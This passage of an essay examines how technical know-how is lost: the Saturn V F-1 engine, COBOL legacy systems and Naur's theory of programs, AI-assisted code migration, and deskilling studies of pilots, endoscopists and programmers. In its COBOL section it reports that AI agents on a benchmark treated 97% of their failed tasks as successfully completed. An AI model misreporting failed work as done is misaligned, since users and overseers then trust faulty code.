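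Betts said that engineers today might throw away parts with such flaws, and that the team wanted to learn which imperfections an engine could tolerate. Inspectors need this knowledge as much as builders do. An inspector can see from a drawing where the hole should be, but not whether a shallow mark beside it is dangerous. Somebody at Rocketdyne had been confident enough to decide that it was not. The inspection logs that Marshall listed for destruction in 1991 might have contained such decisions.

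Other gaps dated from the 1960s. Early F-1s had tended to explode on the test stand because the burning propellant began to swirl thousands of times a second. The designers cured this by fixing barriers, called baffles, to the injector plate. They found a working arrangement by trial and error, and nobody knew whether it was the best one. The baffles take up room that could hold more injector holes, which reduces the engine's power somewhat, so the Marshall team hoped to find out by computer modelling whether the engine could work without them. As with Fogbank's impurity, even a perfect record of what the makers knew would not have answered the question.

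The team next wanted to run part of an F-1, so it removed the gas generator, a small rocket engine that drives the fuel pumps, from engine F-6049. That engine had been meant for Apollo 11 until a fault was found in a test. The metal was in excellent condition, but the seals and gaskets had hardened or rotted. Plastics had changed so much since the 1960s that replacing these parts took a good deal of chemistry. Engineers who had worked on the original F-1 at Rocketdyne advised the team.

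According to Reeves's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket* (2013), Marshall fired the gas generator eleven times in January 2013, the last time on 24 January. The generator produced about 31,000 pounds of force, roughly 2% of the thrust of a whole F-1. Modern instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013).

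The firings show that a small team with old hardware, some drawings and a few veterans to ask can learn a great deal in about a year, but not that the team could have made an F-1. Rocketdyne had made most of the gas generator in the 1960s, and had finished the difficult joining and machining before Case and Betts were born. The team never tried to fire a complete engine, and Marshall had long since converted the stands it would have needed.

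Chris Crumbly, who managed advanced development for the new rocket, described another use for the exercise. He said in a NASA press release that working on such hardware made staff "smart buyers" of what industry supplied. NASA still buys most of its rockets from contractors, so its engineers have to judge designs and parts that other people produced. Crumbly evidently thought that handling an engine would help them do this. The release gives no evidence that it did, but in it a large buyer says plainly that checking other people's work takes some practical knowledge of one's own.

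### Lost, discontinued or unwanted

People who discuss the Saturn V often confuse three claims. The first is that nobody can rebuild it, a claim that the title of an April 2026 blog post, *The Engine We Cannot Rebuild* (2026), makes about the F-1. The second is that somebody could rebuild it at a price, which was Rocketdyne's position in 1992. The third is that nobody would want the same design again, whatever the price.

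The claim that nobody can rebuild the F-1 means that no realistic amount of money, time and people would be enough. Rocketdyne put the cost of recovery at $315 million and stated how many people it could call on. Whether anybody would want the engine is a separate question, which depends on how the resources needed to recover it compare with the alternatives.

Suppose a new engine would do the same job, with a development cost of D and a unit price of v. Restarting the old one saves money only if

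R + nu < D + nv

For an engine already in production, D is close to zero, which is a large advantage when the order is small. Day's 2006 comparison, in 2005 dollars, put the cost of 40 F-1As at about $32 million each, including the restart. A disposable version of the Space Shuttle's main engine would have cost $40 million and had less than a quarter of the thrust, so the F-1A still compared well. But NASA was also considering the RS-68, which was already in production for the Delta 4 rocket and so needed no restart. Its other customers would also share the cost of the production line. Day thought the figures were too rough for a firm conclusion.

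Almost nobody has proposed an exact copy. Shelton and Murphy wanted to strengthen several parts of the F-1 and replace materials such as asbestos. In 2012 Rocketdyne and a partner, Dynetics, offered NASA another version, the F-1B, whose combustion chamber and nozzle would have 40 manufactured parts between them instead of 5,600. The new design would have eliminated much of the welding that Case admired, along with the need for people who could do it, but NASA never ordered the engine.

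A capability is discontinued when its owner has stopped using it but still has enough people, records and tools to resume at a cost it can estimate. It is lost when the owner would have to rediscover how to do it, so any estimate would be largely a guess. By this standard the F-1 was still only discontinued in 1992. It has moved some way towards being lost since then because its makers have died, although the scans and cheaper ways of making tools have made recovery easier. The rest of the Saturn V is in a worse position because its stages had no retention program comparable to Rocketdyne's, as far as the published record shows, and the 1992 estimates do not cover them.

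NASA could leave all this unresolved because no rocket in service depended on the F-1, and it could buy a different engine. The owner of an old system still in daily use has less freedom, because the system has to keep working while someone learns how to repair or replace it.

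## COBOL: programs that outlive the people who understood them

A legacy system is an old computer system still in use whose language, hardware or design few people now know or support. Many of the largest are written in COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language). The American computer makers and government users who designed it wanted both managers and programmers to be able to read it, so its commands are English words such as ADD and MOVE. A typical COBOL program does something simple to a very large number of records, such as reading a file of accounts, calculating the interest on each, and writing the results to another file. Most of these programs run on mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments use to process transactions in bulk.

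COBOL handles money well. It calculates in decimal digits, whereas most newer languages store fractions in binary by default, and binary cannot represent $0.10 exactly. COBOL also drops any digits beyond the cent unless the programmer writes ROUNDED, so interest of $10.019 becomes $10.01 without that instruction and $10.02 with it. A one-cent difference on each of ten million accounts adds up to $100,000, so anyone replacing a program has to know whether the old one rounds.

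Almost 40% of the world's banks still depend on COBOL, according to an OpenAI figure reported in 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026). OpenAI sells tools for replacing COBOL, so it has an interest in the figure. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *COBOL still runs critical business systems* that the programs process transactions reliably and that decades of business rules and links to other data have grown up around the code. These reasons for keeping COBOL have little to do with the language itself.

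### Naur's theory of a program

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985), by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, is the classic account of what is lost when a program's authors leave. Naur started from the fact that programs have to change because the activities they support, such as paying pensions, change. Whoever changes a program has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur thought this resemblance could not be reduced to rules, any more than the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. Programmers learn to see it by working on the program.

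Naur called the resulting understanding a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, people who have a theory can do something well and also explain it, defend it and answer questions about it. The theory of a program is its programmers' understanding of why it is the way it is and how it can be changed.

This theory goes beyond the code and documents in three ways. The programmers can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, and what they left out as irrelevant. They can justify each part. They can also tell which versions of a change extend the design naturally and which are patches that make the next change harder, even though all of them may give correct results today.

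Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up, even if it kept running and producing useful results. The death becomes visible when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. (A team can also lose its grasp of new code, a problem programmers now call cognitive debt.) Newcomers can take over a living program by working beside the people who know it, much as a student learns an instrument from a teacher. But Naur held that reviving a dead program from its documentation alone was "strictly impossible". He advised discarding the code and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

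Naur based this on two cases. In the first, group A had written a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group B wanted to adapt it to another computer and a slightly larger language. B received the annotated code, a long written discussion of the design, and personal advice from A. On several major points, B still proposed additions that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure, although the documents discussed at length the facilities B should have used. A's members saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the additions these programmers made had rendered it ineffective.

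The second case was a program of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories, which its producer adapted to each customer's site. The producer's staff who diagnosed faults had worked on it full time since the design stage. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help. The programmers who ran it at customers' sites had documentation and full guidance, yet regularly got stuck on problems that the producer's staff solved easily.

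These are anecdotes, partly second-hand, and they don't establish that revival is impossible. B did get the compiler it wanted, and its successors kept modifying the compiler for years. Naur complained in the same paper that nobody had tested programming methods in proper controlled experiments, but he offered none to support the theory view.

Programmers still argue about the claim. Sweigart (2025), in *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"*, objects that reading source code is a slow and messy way to understand a program, but it works. On this view, documents fall short mainly because organisations neglect them once the software runs. The disagreement is smaller than the word "impossible" suggests, because Naur also wrote that a revival would be costly and might produce a theory that differs from the original and doesn't fully match the code. So a new team can come to some understanding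 of an old program, but it can't be sure where that understanding departs from the first team's reasons.

### A rule whose reason is missing

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, used to publish the COBOL programs that calculated its payments. Rosenbaum, in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?*, quotes a rule from the one for hospices. If a bill carries the code 0652 and the number of units is above 0 and below 32, the rate in dollars is

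98.19 × W + 44.72

where W is an index of local wages. Where W is 1, the hospice gets $142.91.

Anyone can follow these lines, but understanding the number 32 requires knowing Medicare's rules. Code 0652 stands for continuous home care, which hospices bill in quarter-hours. The higher rate for this care starts at eight hours, or 32 quarter-hours. A programmer who knows this also knows that the line will have to change if Medicare changes the billing unit or the eight-hour threshold.

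Now suppose that the pension office with the forty-year-old program finds these lines in it:

```
IF PAY-GROUP = 7
    ADD 1 TO PAY-DAY
END-IF
```

A pension office's COBOL program might contain lines that pay pensioners in group 7 a day late, though no law or manual mentions the group. Perhaps a bank that closed in 1994 needed the extra day to load the office's magnetic tapes, in which case the office could safely delete the lines. Or perhaps the delay gives another program time to deduct money that these pensioners owe under court orders, and without it the office would pay out sums it could never recover. Tests would not show why the delay was added, because they would only confirm that it happens.

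Suppose the delay costs $2,000 a year in complaints and upkeep, and the team sees a 5% chance that removing it would cause $1 million in wrong payments. The expected cost of removal is $50,000, or 25 years' savings, so a sensible manager leaves the lines alone. If the office makes the same sensible choice for a thousand such rules, it can end up with a program that nobody dares to change. An auditor can establish that group 7 is paid late but not whether that is a mistake, which somebody who was there in 1985 could easily answer.

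### The American government's oldest systems

Nobody has counted how many COBOL programs have outlived the people who understood them. GAO, the congressional auditor that investigated Fogbank, has twice listed the federal systems most in need of replacement.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) drew up its first list of ten critical legacy systems in June 2019. The systems were about 8 to 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023). By February 2025 agencies had modernised three of the ten. FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025) names those agencies as the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. Of the other seven systems, agencies expected to finish four within a few years and two in five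 years or more, while one had no completion date.

The second list is in GAO's *Information Technology* (July 2025). GAO asked each of 24 agencies to name the three old systems it most needed to modernise, then scored the 69 systems they named on 16 attributes, including age, supplier support, programming language and security. The eleven with the highest scores were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses. Both Treasury systems in this group use COBOL and assembly language, which is close to a machine's own instructions.

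Only three of these eleven systems had complete modernisation plans, which GAO defined as having milestones, a description of the work, and a decision about what to do with the old system. Six had partial plans and two had none. Yet agencies had reportedly already started modernising seven of the eight systems without complete plans. By February 2026 Congress had not acted on GAO's suggestion to require such plans.

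GAO picked the worst cases, so its lists can't show how common the problem is. GAO also didn't test whether anyone still understood the programs. An agency that cannot describe the work needed to replace its system may no longer know what the system does, or it may be bad at planning.

### Sudden demands on old programs

The pandemic strained some of these systems in the spring of 2020. New American claims for unemployment benefit rose from a little over 200,000 a week to more than 6 million by the end of March. At the same time, Congress added $600 to the weekly payment and extended benefits to self-employed people, whom the states' systems had not been built to pay. Many of those systems were decades old and written in COBOL. In early April, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly asked for volunteers who knew the language. People in many states waited weeks for their money.

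The episode was only partly a COBOL crisis, though it became the standard example of one. The number of claims would have strained a modern system too. Later that year, the historian Mar Hicks argued that New Jersey's COBOL programs had held up and that the breakdowns were caused by the website in front of them, which was written in Java, a newer language. The new benefit rules are closer to Naur's point, because they required states to change their programs quickly as well as process more claims.

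A larger dispute began in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, reportedly wanted to use AI to move the Social Security Administration off COBOL within months. The agency pays benefits to more than 70 million people. *CoSTAR* (2026), a paper on summarising COBOL code, estimates that the agency has more than 60 million lines of it. According to Reader Supported News' *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, this code issues Social Security numbers, manages payments and calculates how much each person should get. A former senior technologist at the agency warned that even minor changes could cause failures across several programs. The consultant Dan Hon said that the schedule would suit only someone who didn't mind people getting the wrong benefits or none.

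Accounts of the schedule differ. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* cites a person with knowledge of the project who expected the work to take three years and cost about $1 billion. In the same article, Representative Gerald Connolly, relying on a whistleblower at the agency, describes a plan to replace the COBOL within weeks or months. The agency did not respond to the reporters.

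The length of the schedule affects how much of the code people can read. Over three years, or about 750 working days, a team would have to read 80,000 lines a day. If one programmer could read and check 1,000 lines a day, that would take 80 programmers. A six-month schedule would need more than 450, so in practice people would not read most of the code.

The agency had planned for years to move from COBOL to languages such as Java, and the critics were not defending COBOL. Brune, an agency official, described it as stable in a Federal News Network article, but found the periodic changes hard to manage in so large an agency. Hager (2025) drew on dozens of insiders and 15 hours of interviews with the agency's former acting chief for *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security*, and reported that DOGE had ignored upgrades the agency urgently needed.

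In May 2025, the tax agency was apparently abandoning efforts to modernise its source code and planning to maintain the old systems instead. Congressional staff heard this at a Treasury briefing, according to *Letter From Gwen S. Moore and Suzan K. DelBene*, written by the two House members. DOGE employees at the same briefing said they were excited about using AI on COBOL.

### What AI translation has done so far

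Large conversions were possible before today's AI. Medicare finished moving its payment programs from COBOL to Java in January 2022, as Rosenbaum notes, ten months before ChatGPT appeared. AI could make such work faster and cheaper, but few organisations have published results from a finished migration.

Most of the work on record consists of reading old code rather than replacing it. Kresimir Mudrovcic, a consultant whose team used AI while modernising a European government agency's pension system, compared such upgrades to archaeology in the Insurance Journal article, and the tools to an experienced old colleague. Kalohia (2026), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL*, used AI to recover requirements from 3.4 million lines of an organisation's code, and reports that the analysis went a little over three times as fast. This gain is useful but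 much smaller than the sales talk implies.

The Canadian province of Alberta reports that its AI agents searched more than 466 million lines of government code for errors and vulnerabilities in 20 hours, and that staff reviewed the findings before fixing anything, according to BetaKit's *Alberta is open-sourcing its AI playbook for government*. The province estimates that people would have needed more than six years. At about 6,500 lines a second, staff could check only what the agents flagged, so they would not have seen any faults the agents missed. The province also forecasts that AI can cut the cost of modernising its systems to 5% of the $2 billion it would otherwise take, as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Alberta government uses Claude to check its code*, though reviewing the code does not in itself replace those systems.

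COBOL is difficult for AI models partly because their training data contains little of it. Banks and governments keep their programs private, and *CoSTAR* cites a count in which COBOL makes up 0.0186% of programming-language text. COBOL also has features that other languages lack. *SEDCoT* (2026) mentions its decimal arithmetic and the starting values it automatically gives variables. A translation that looks right can still handle either of these incorrectly.

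In early 2026, AI tools often made mistakes with COBOL. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18.1% on the COBOL portion of *Legacy-Bench*, a test of AI agents on old programming languages by the software company Factory. In 97% of all failures on the test, the agent treated the task as successfully completed.

By October 2026 the results were much better. OpenAI tested its models on converting COBOL programs into five newer languages without changing their behaviour, including how they handled surplus decimals and missing records. The best model scored 97.9%, according to 24matins. If that is the share of programs converted correctly, an agency with 10,000 programs would have about 210 faulty ones to find. OpenAI still recommends expert review and full tests against the business rules and the other systems involved.

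An independent test gives a more puzzling result. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), models rewrote ten COBOL systems in Java and 30 programs from modern languages, and hidden tests compared the behaviour of old and new. The COBOL systems carry a quarter of the weight in the overall score S. If M is the score on the modern languages, the COBOL score is

C = 4S − 3M

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65.12% overall and 63.5% on the modern languages, which implies a COBOL score of about 70%. Many other models also scored about 70% on COBOL, including the older GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored only 40.4% on the modern languages. This pattern suggests that the models reproduced seven of the ten COBOL systems almost perfectly, and that the other three were too hard for all of them or had faulty tests. Vals AI has since revised its test suites.

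Unlike these tests, which measure behaviour, Rosenbaum's measured understanding. It came close to Naur's hard case of reviving a program from its text alone. His team removed the comments from two Medicare payment programs, of 4,692 and 18,835 lines, and had Claude Opus 4.6 extract the business rules from each program three times. On the longer program, the output mentioned only 24% to 35% of the named blocks of code and included no rules from the block that decides whether Medicare pays a claim. The run with the most rules also gave plausible but wrong dollar amounts, such as a limit of $1,300 instead of $1,288. In the hospice rule with the number 32, the model dropped the condition that the units must be above 0.

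Rosenbaum's company sells a competing tool, and newer models would probably do better. Even so, a reviewer who read only the extracted rules would have had no sign that the main calculation was missing.

Some programmers think that no improvement in the models will be enough. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"*, argues that a language model cannot have a theory of a program, because it learns from the products of other people's work without doing the work. Even if that is right, it is a weak objection to translation, because a faithful translator needs to preserve what the program does but doesn't need to know why. It would carry the extra day for pay group 7 into Java unchanged, and the office would then have a Java program that nobody understood.

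### Programmers, money or rules

The supposed shortage of COBOL programmers may be a distraction. The language is small and readable, and beginners used to learn it. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary in 2025, learned it when he started college in 1980. Any competent programmer might be able to pick it up, and agencies may instead lack money, or knowledge of the rules inside the programs.

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's work on the subject, said in GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that modernisation projects commonly ran short of both funding and expertise. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems. The Medicare conversion and the three finished systems on GAO's first list show that agencies can replace old programs if they persist.

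Walsh also said that many of the staff who could maintain the systems had retired, and that people who could write the old languages were getting harder to find. Companies have sometimes brought former employees back from retirement. These employees know both the language and the particular system, so rehiring them doesn't show which kind of knowledge the company lacked.

AI helps distinguish these, because it has made skill in COBOL much easier to obtain. If a lack of that skill had been the main obstacle, experienced COBOL developers should now have little to add. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) describes an AI model trained specially for COBOL, which experienced developers tried in realistic settings. They found it useful, especially for migration, but the study concluded that human oversight and knowledge of the wider system remained essential.

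On the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user alexpham14 blamed the difficulty on "forty years of undocumented business logic quirks". Another user replied that somebody should then document the quirks, and that a human new to the code would fail too. Both points are fair, but documenting the quirks takes somebody who knows them, and a newcomer can ask a colleague. Mistral AI's *Legacy code modernization* describes moving a client's program out of Fortran, another old language. The first job was to build a way of proving that the old and new versions agreed, and the client's own reservoir engineers had to point out which intermediate results mattered.

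The objection is largely right about the language, but it is weaker against the claim that records leave out what practitioners know, because knowledge of the rules is a large part of what Naur meant by a theory. How much of that knowledge an organisation can recover depends on where the rules came from. The reason for Medicare's 32 units is in published rules, so an outsider can look it up. The reason for the pay group 7 lines is harder to recover, because the office has to find someone who remembers it or remove the lines and see whether anyone complains.

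## How skills fade, or never form, when a machine does the work

The Fogbank plant lost its workers after production stopped, and many government offices lost their COBOL programmers to retirement. A machine that takes over a job can cause a similar loss of know-how even while the work continues and the staff remain. Suppose the pension office hands its old program to an AI system to maintain. A programmer who has known the code for twenty years stops reading it and slowly forgets how the parts fit together. A trainee who joins later and only ever asks the AI never learns this. After a while the office may stop hiring trainees, or find that nobody applies.

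Evidence that experts forget their skills does not show that novices fail to learn them, or that fewer people enter the trade. Riding a bicycle, for example, is hard to forget, but people still have to practice to learn it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). The paper deals mainly with plants that run a continuous process, such as chemical works, and takes some examples from aircraft.

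Engineers often automate a plant because they consider its human operators slow and unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operators keep the rest, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking control when it fails.

Taking control requires skills that fade without practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overshoot, correct, and overshoot again. Operators who have only watched for a long time may perform like beginners again. They also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

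Operators' knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn it by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. In plants run by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do so.

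The automatic system has also usually failed because something unusual has happened, so the operator who takes over needs more skill than on an ordinary day, despite having had less practice than ever.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If so, a plant may run well for years after automation and then get into trouble when the former manual operators retire. A study done soon after automation could easily miss this, because everyone in it would have learned to do the job manually.

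Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. The paper calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in training people.

The paper cites some studies of operators but is mostly reasoning, and it does not estimate how fast or how far skills decline.

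### What airline pilots forget

Aviation researchers have long studied forgetting, because regulators have to decide how long a pilot can go without flying before needing more practice. In an experiment published in 1971, pilots learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skill in reading the instruments and moving the controls, but their mental skills, such as remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, declined significantly.

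Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator. The pilots flew parts of a flight on autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed which way to steer, then by hand without that display. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both aids off.

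The pilots had lost little of their skill at flying by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases on autopilot, 11 of 48 by hand with the steering display, and 7 of 48 by hand without it. Differences of this size could be due to chance. They had more trouble in the hurried climb after an abandoned landing, straying from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two hand-flown versions.

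Casner and colleagues then took away the computer that normally navigates, so the pilots had to use radio beacons, which all of them had learned to use but none had practised with recently. Most could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but the pilots missed their assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. The researchers also secretly switched off the warning system and made instruments fail, to see whether the pilots would notice. The mental tasks caused more frequent and more serious problems than the manual ones. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position was "flat-out intellectual work".

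Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the display. Their performance on the mental tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was on. Pilots who supervise the computer attentively may keep their skills, or pilots with weaker skills may be less interested in what the computer is doing.

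The study is small, and nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so it shows which skills were weak in 2014 but not how far each had declined. But the pattern matches the 1971 experiment, in which the researchers had a baseline.

According to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert on manual flying in 2013 and updated it in 2017. In early 2022 the agency was citing persistent "vulnerabilities of flight crew automation management", as Werfelman (2022) reported in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, and its draft guidance suggested more opportunities for flying by hand. The final version, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends practices to airlines for manual flying and for monitoring the automation. The FAA's concern doesn't measure skill loss, but the agency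 sees the accident reports and evidently thought the problem persisted.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI systems can now mark anything suspicious in the video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost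 28 years' experience.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect could be small or large. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

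The main objection is that the study was observational. The days with AI were chosen at random, but examinations were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the system arrived, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres with room for other patients. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that workload or tiredness alone might lead doctors to find fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

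A record of how long the doctors spent looking would have helped to settle this, but Zhou (2025) noted in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study had none.

The results with AI switched on are puzzling too, because randomised trials have generally found that AI raises the detection rate. With it on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than they had found unaided before the system arrived, although this difference could be due to chance. The Polish figures fit two explanations. The extra work may have made everyone less thorough, lowering detection on all days, with AI making up only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some earlier trials made AI look better than it was, because doctors who were used to it did worse without it.

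A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

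| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the trial could have missed a moderate decline. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

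Both studies could also be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI has gone. In that case, the Polish doctors would have become less attentive rather than less able. The adenomas they missed would matter just as much to patients, but a hospital that had to do without AI for a month could expect its doctors to recover.

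*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classed the Polish result as a signal that needs testing. That seems right. Experts may well lose some skill to AI, but the medical evidence is still thin, and the older evidence from pilots shows more clearly which skills fade first than how fast they fade.

### Learning to program with an AI's help

Researchers can study novices more easily, because they can give people something new to learn and randomly choose who gets help. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 programmers through a fellows programme at Anthropic. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious interest in finding that they hinder learning.

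All the programmers knew Python, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. The second was to fetch a set of records and handle any that were missing. Half of the programmers could use a chat assistant that had access to their code and could write the complete answer. The other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

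The group with AI scored about half on the quiz, and the group without it scored about two-thirds. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an experiment in learning. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

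The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, as Anthropic stressed in its summary. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

They also watched recordings of the AI users' screens and found six ways of working:

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
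| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to check the code and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

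The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny, so the results don't establish that AI does no harm if people ask it the right questions.

The chat assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and most programmers who use AI now use agents that change the code directly. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more, because they demand less thought. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents a few months later. It measured whether people understood the program they had just made, rather than whether they had learned a tool they could use again in other programs, as Shen and Tamkin had. That understanding is closer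 to what Naur called the theory of a program.

In the experiment, 54 computing students were asked to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half had an AI agent that edited their files. The other half had a deliberately limited chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used the same underlying model, and no group worked without AI.

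The students with the agent finished faster, and their pages met more of the requirements. But they did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. For example, they had to pick out which functions their program contained, or say what a given piece of it was for. They did about as well as the others only on questions about what would happen if someone changed a given piece of code. The students could see that piece when they answered, so general knowledge of web pages may have been enough.

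All the students then had to add features to their own page, such as a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better because they started from better pages. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first page, the students who had written their own code did better.

Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file got 78% of the questions right, while those who just typed their next request, which accepted the changes automatically, got 62%. The first group also knew more about web programming beforehand, which may explain part of the gap. But even this group scored below the average of the students with the chatbot. Programmers increasingly read code written by agents, and if this result holds more widely, that reading does not fully replace writing the code themselves.

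Among students using the chatbot, those who knew more beforehand built better pages. Weak and strong students built equally good pages with the agent, although the strong students still understood theirs better. So a manager who looks only at finished work would have trouble telling which of two new programmers could find a fault in it. The programmers themselves may have a better idea, since the agent users rated their own understanding lower than the chatbot users did. They still preferred the agent, and one said, "I didn't have to think at all."

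Some studies suggest that working with AI can instead help people build skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such research, describes an experiment with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without it, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain was still there a week later. It came mainly from people who had asked the AI to explain things, while those who had asked it to write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a system that points out polyps could plausibly teach a beginner what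 they look like.

So people learn less when AI does the part of the work they would have learned from, not whenever they use it, and an agent does that part unless somebody decides otherwise. This evidence is stronger than the evidence on experts because both experiments assigned tools at random. But each lasted about an hour or two, so neither shows what kind of programmers people become after five years of working this way. They could pick up later what they missed at first.

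### Fewer computing students

A trade can also lose its know-how when too few people join it. When MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, they assumed that the old designers would have no successors.

Undergraduate enrolment in computing at American universities has recently fallen, after years of rapid growth. Students may well be avoiding the field because they expect AI to leave fewer jobs for beginners. But enrolment figures don't include students' reasons, and some of the fall may be a correction after the boom.

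A drop in the number of computing students does not prove that fewer people will become programmers, because many programmers studied something else or taught themselves. The students who stayed away may also have been the least interested in the subject.

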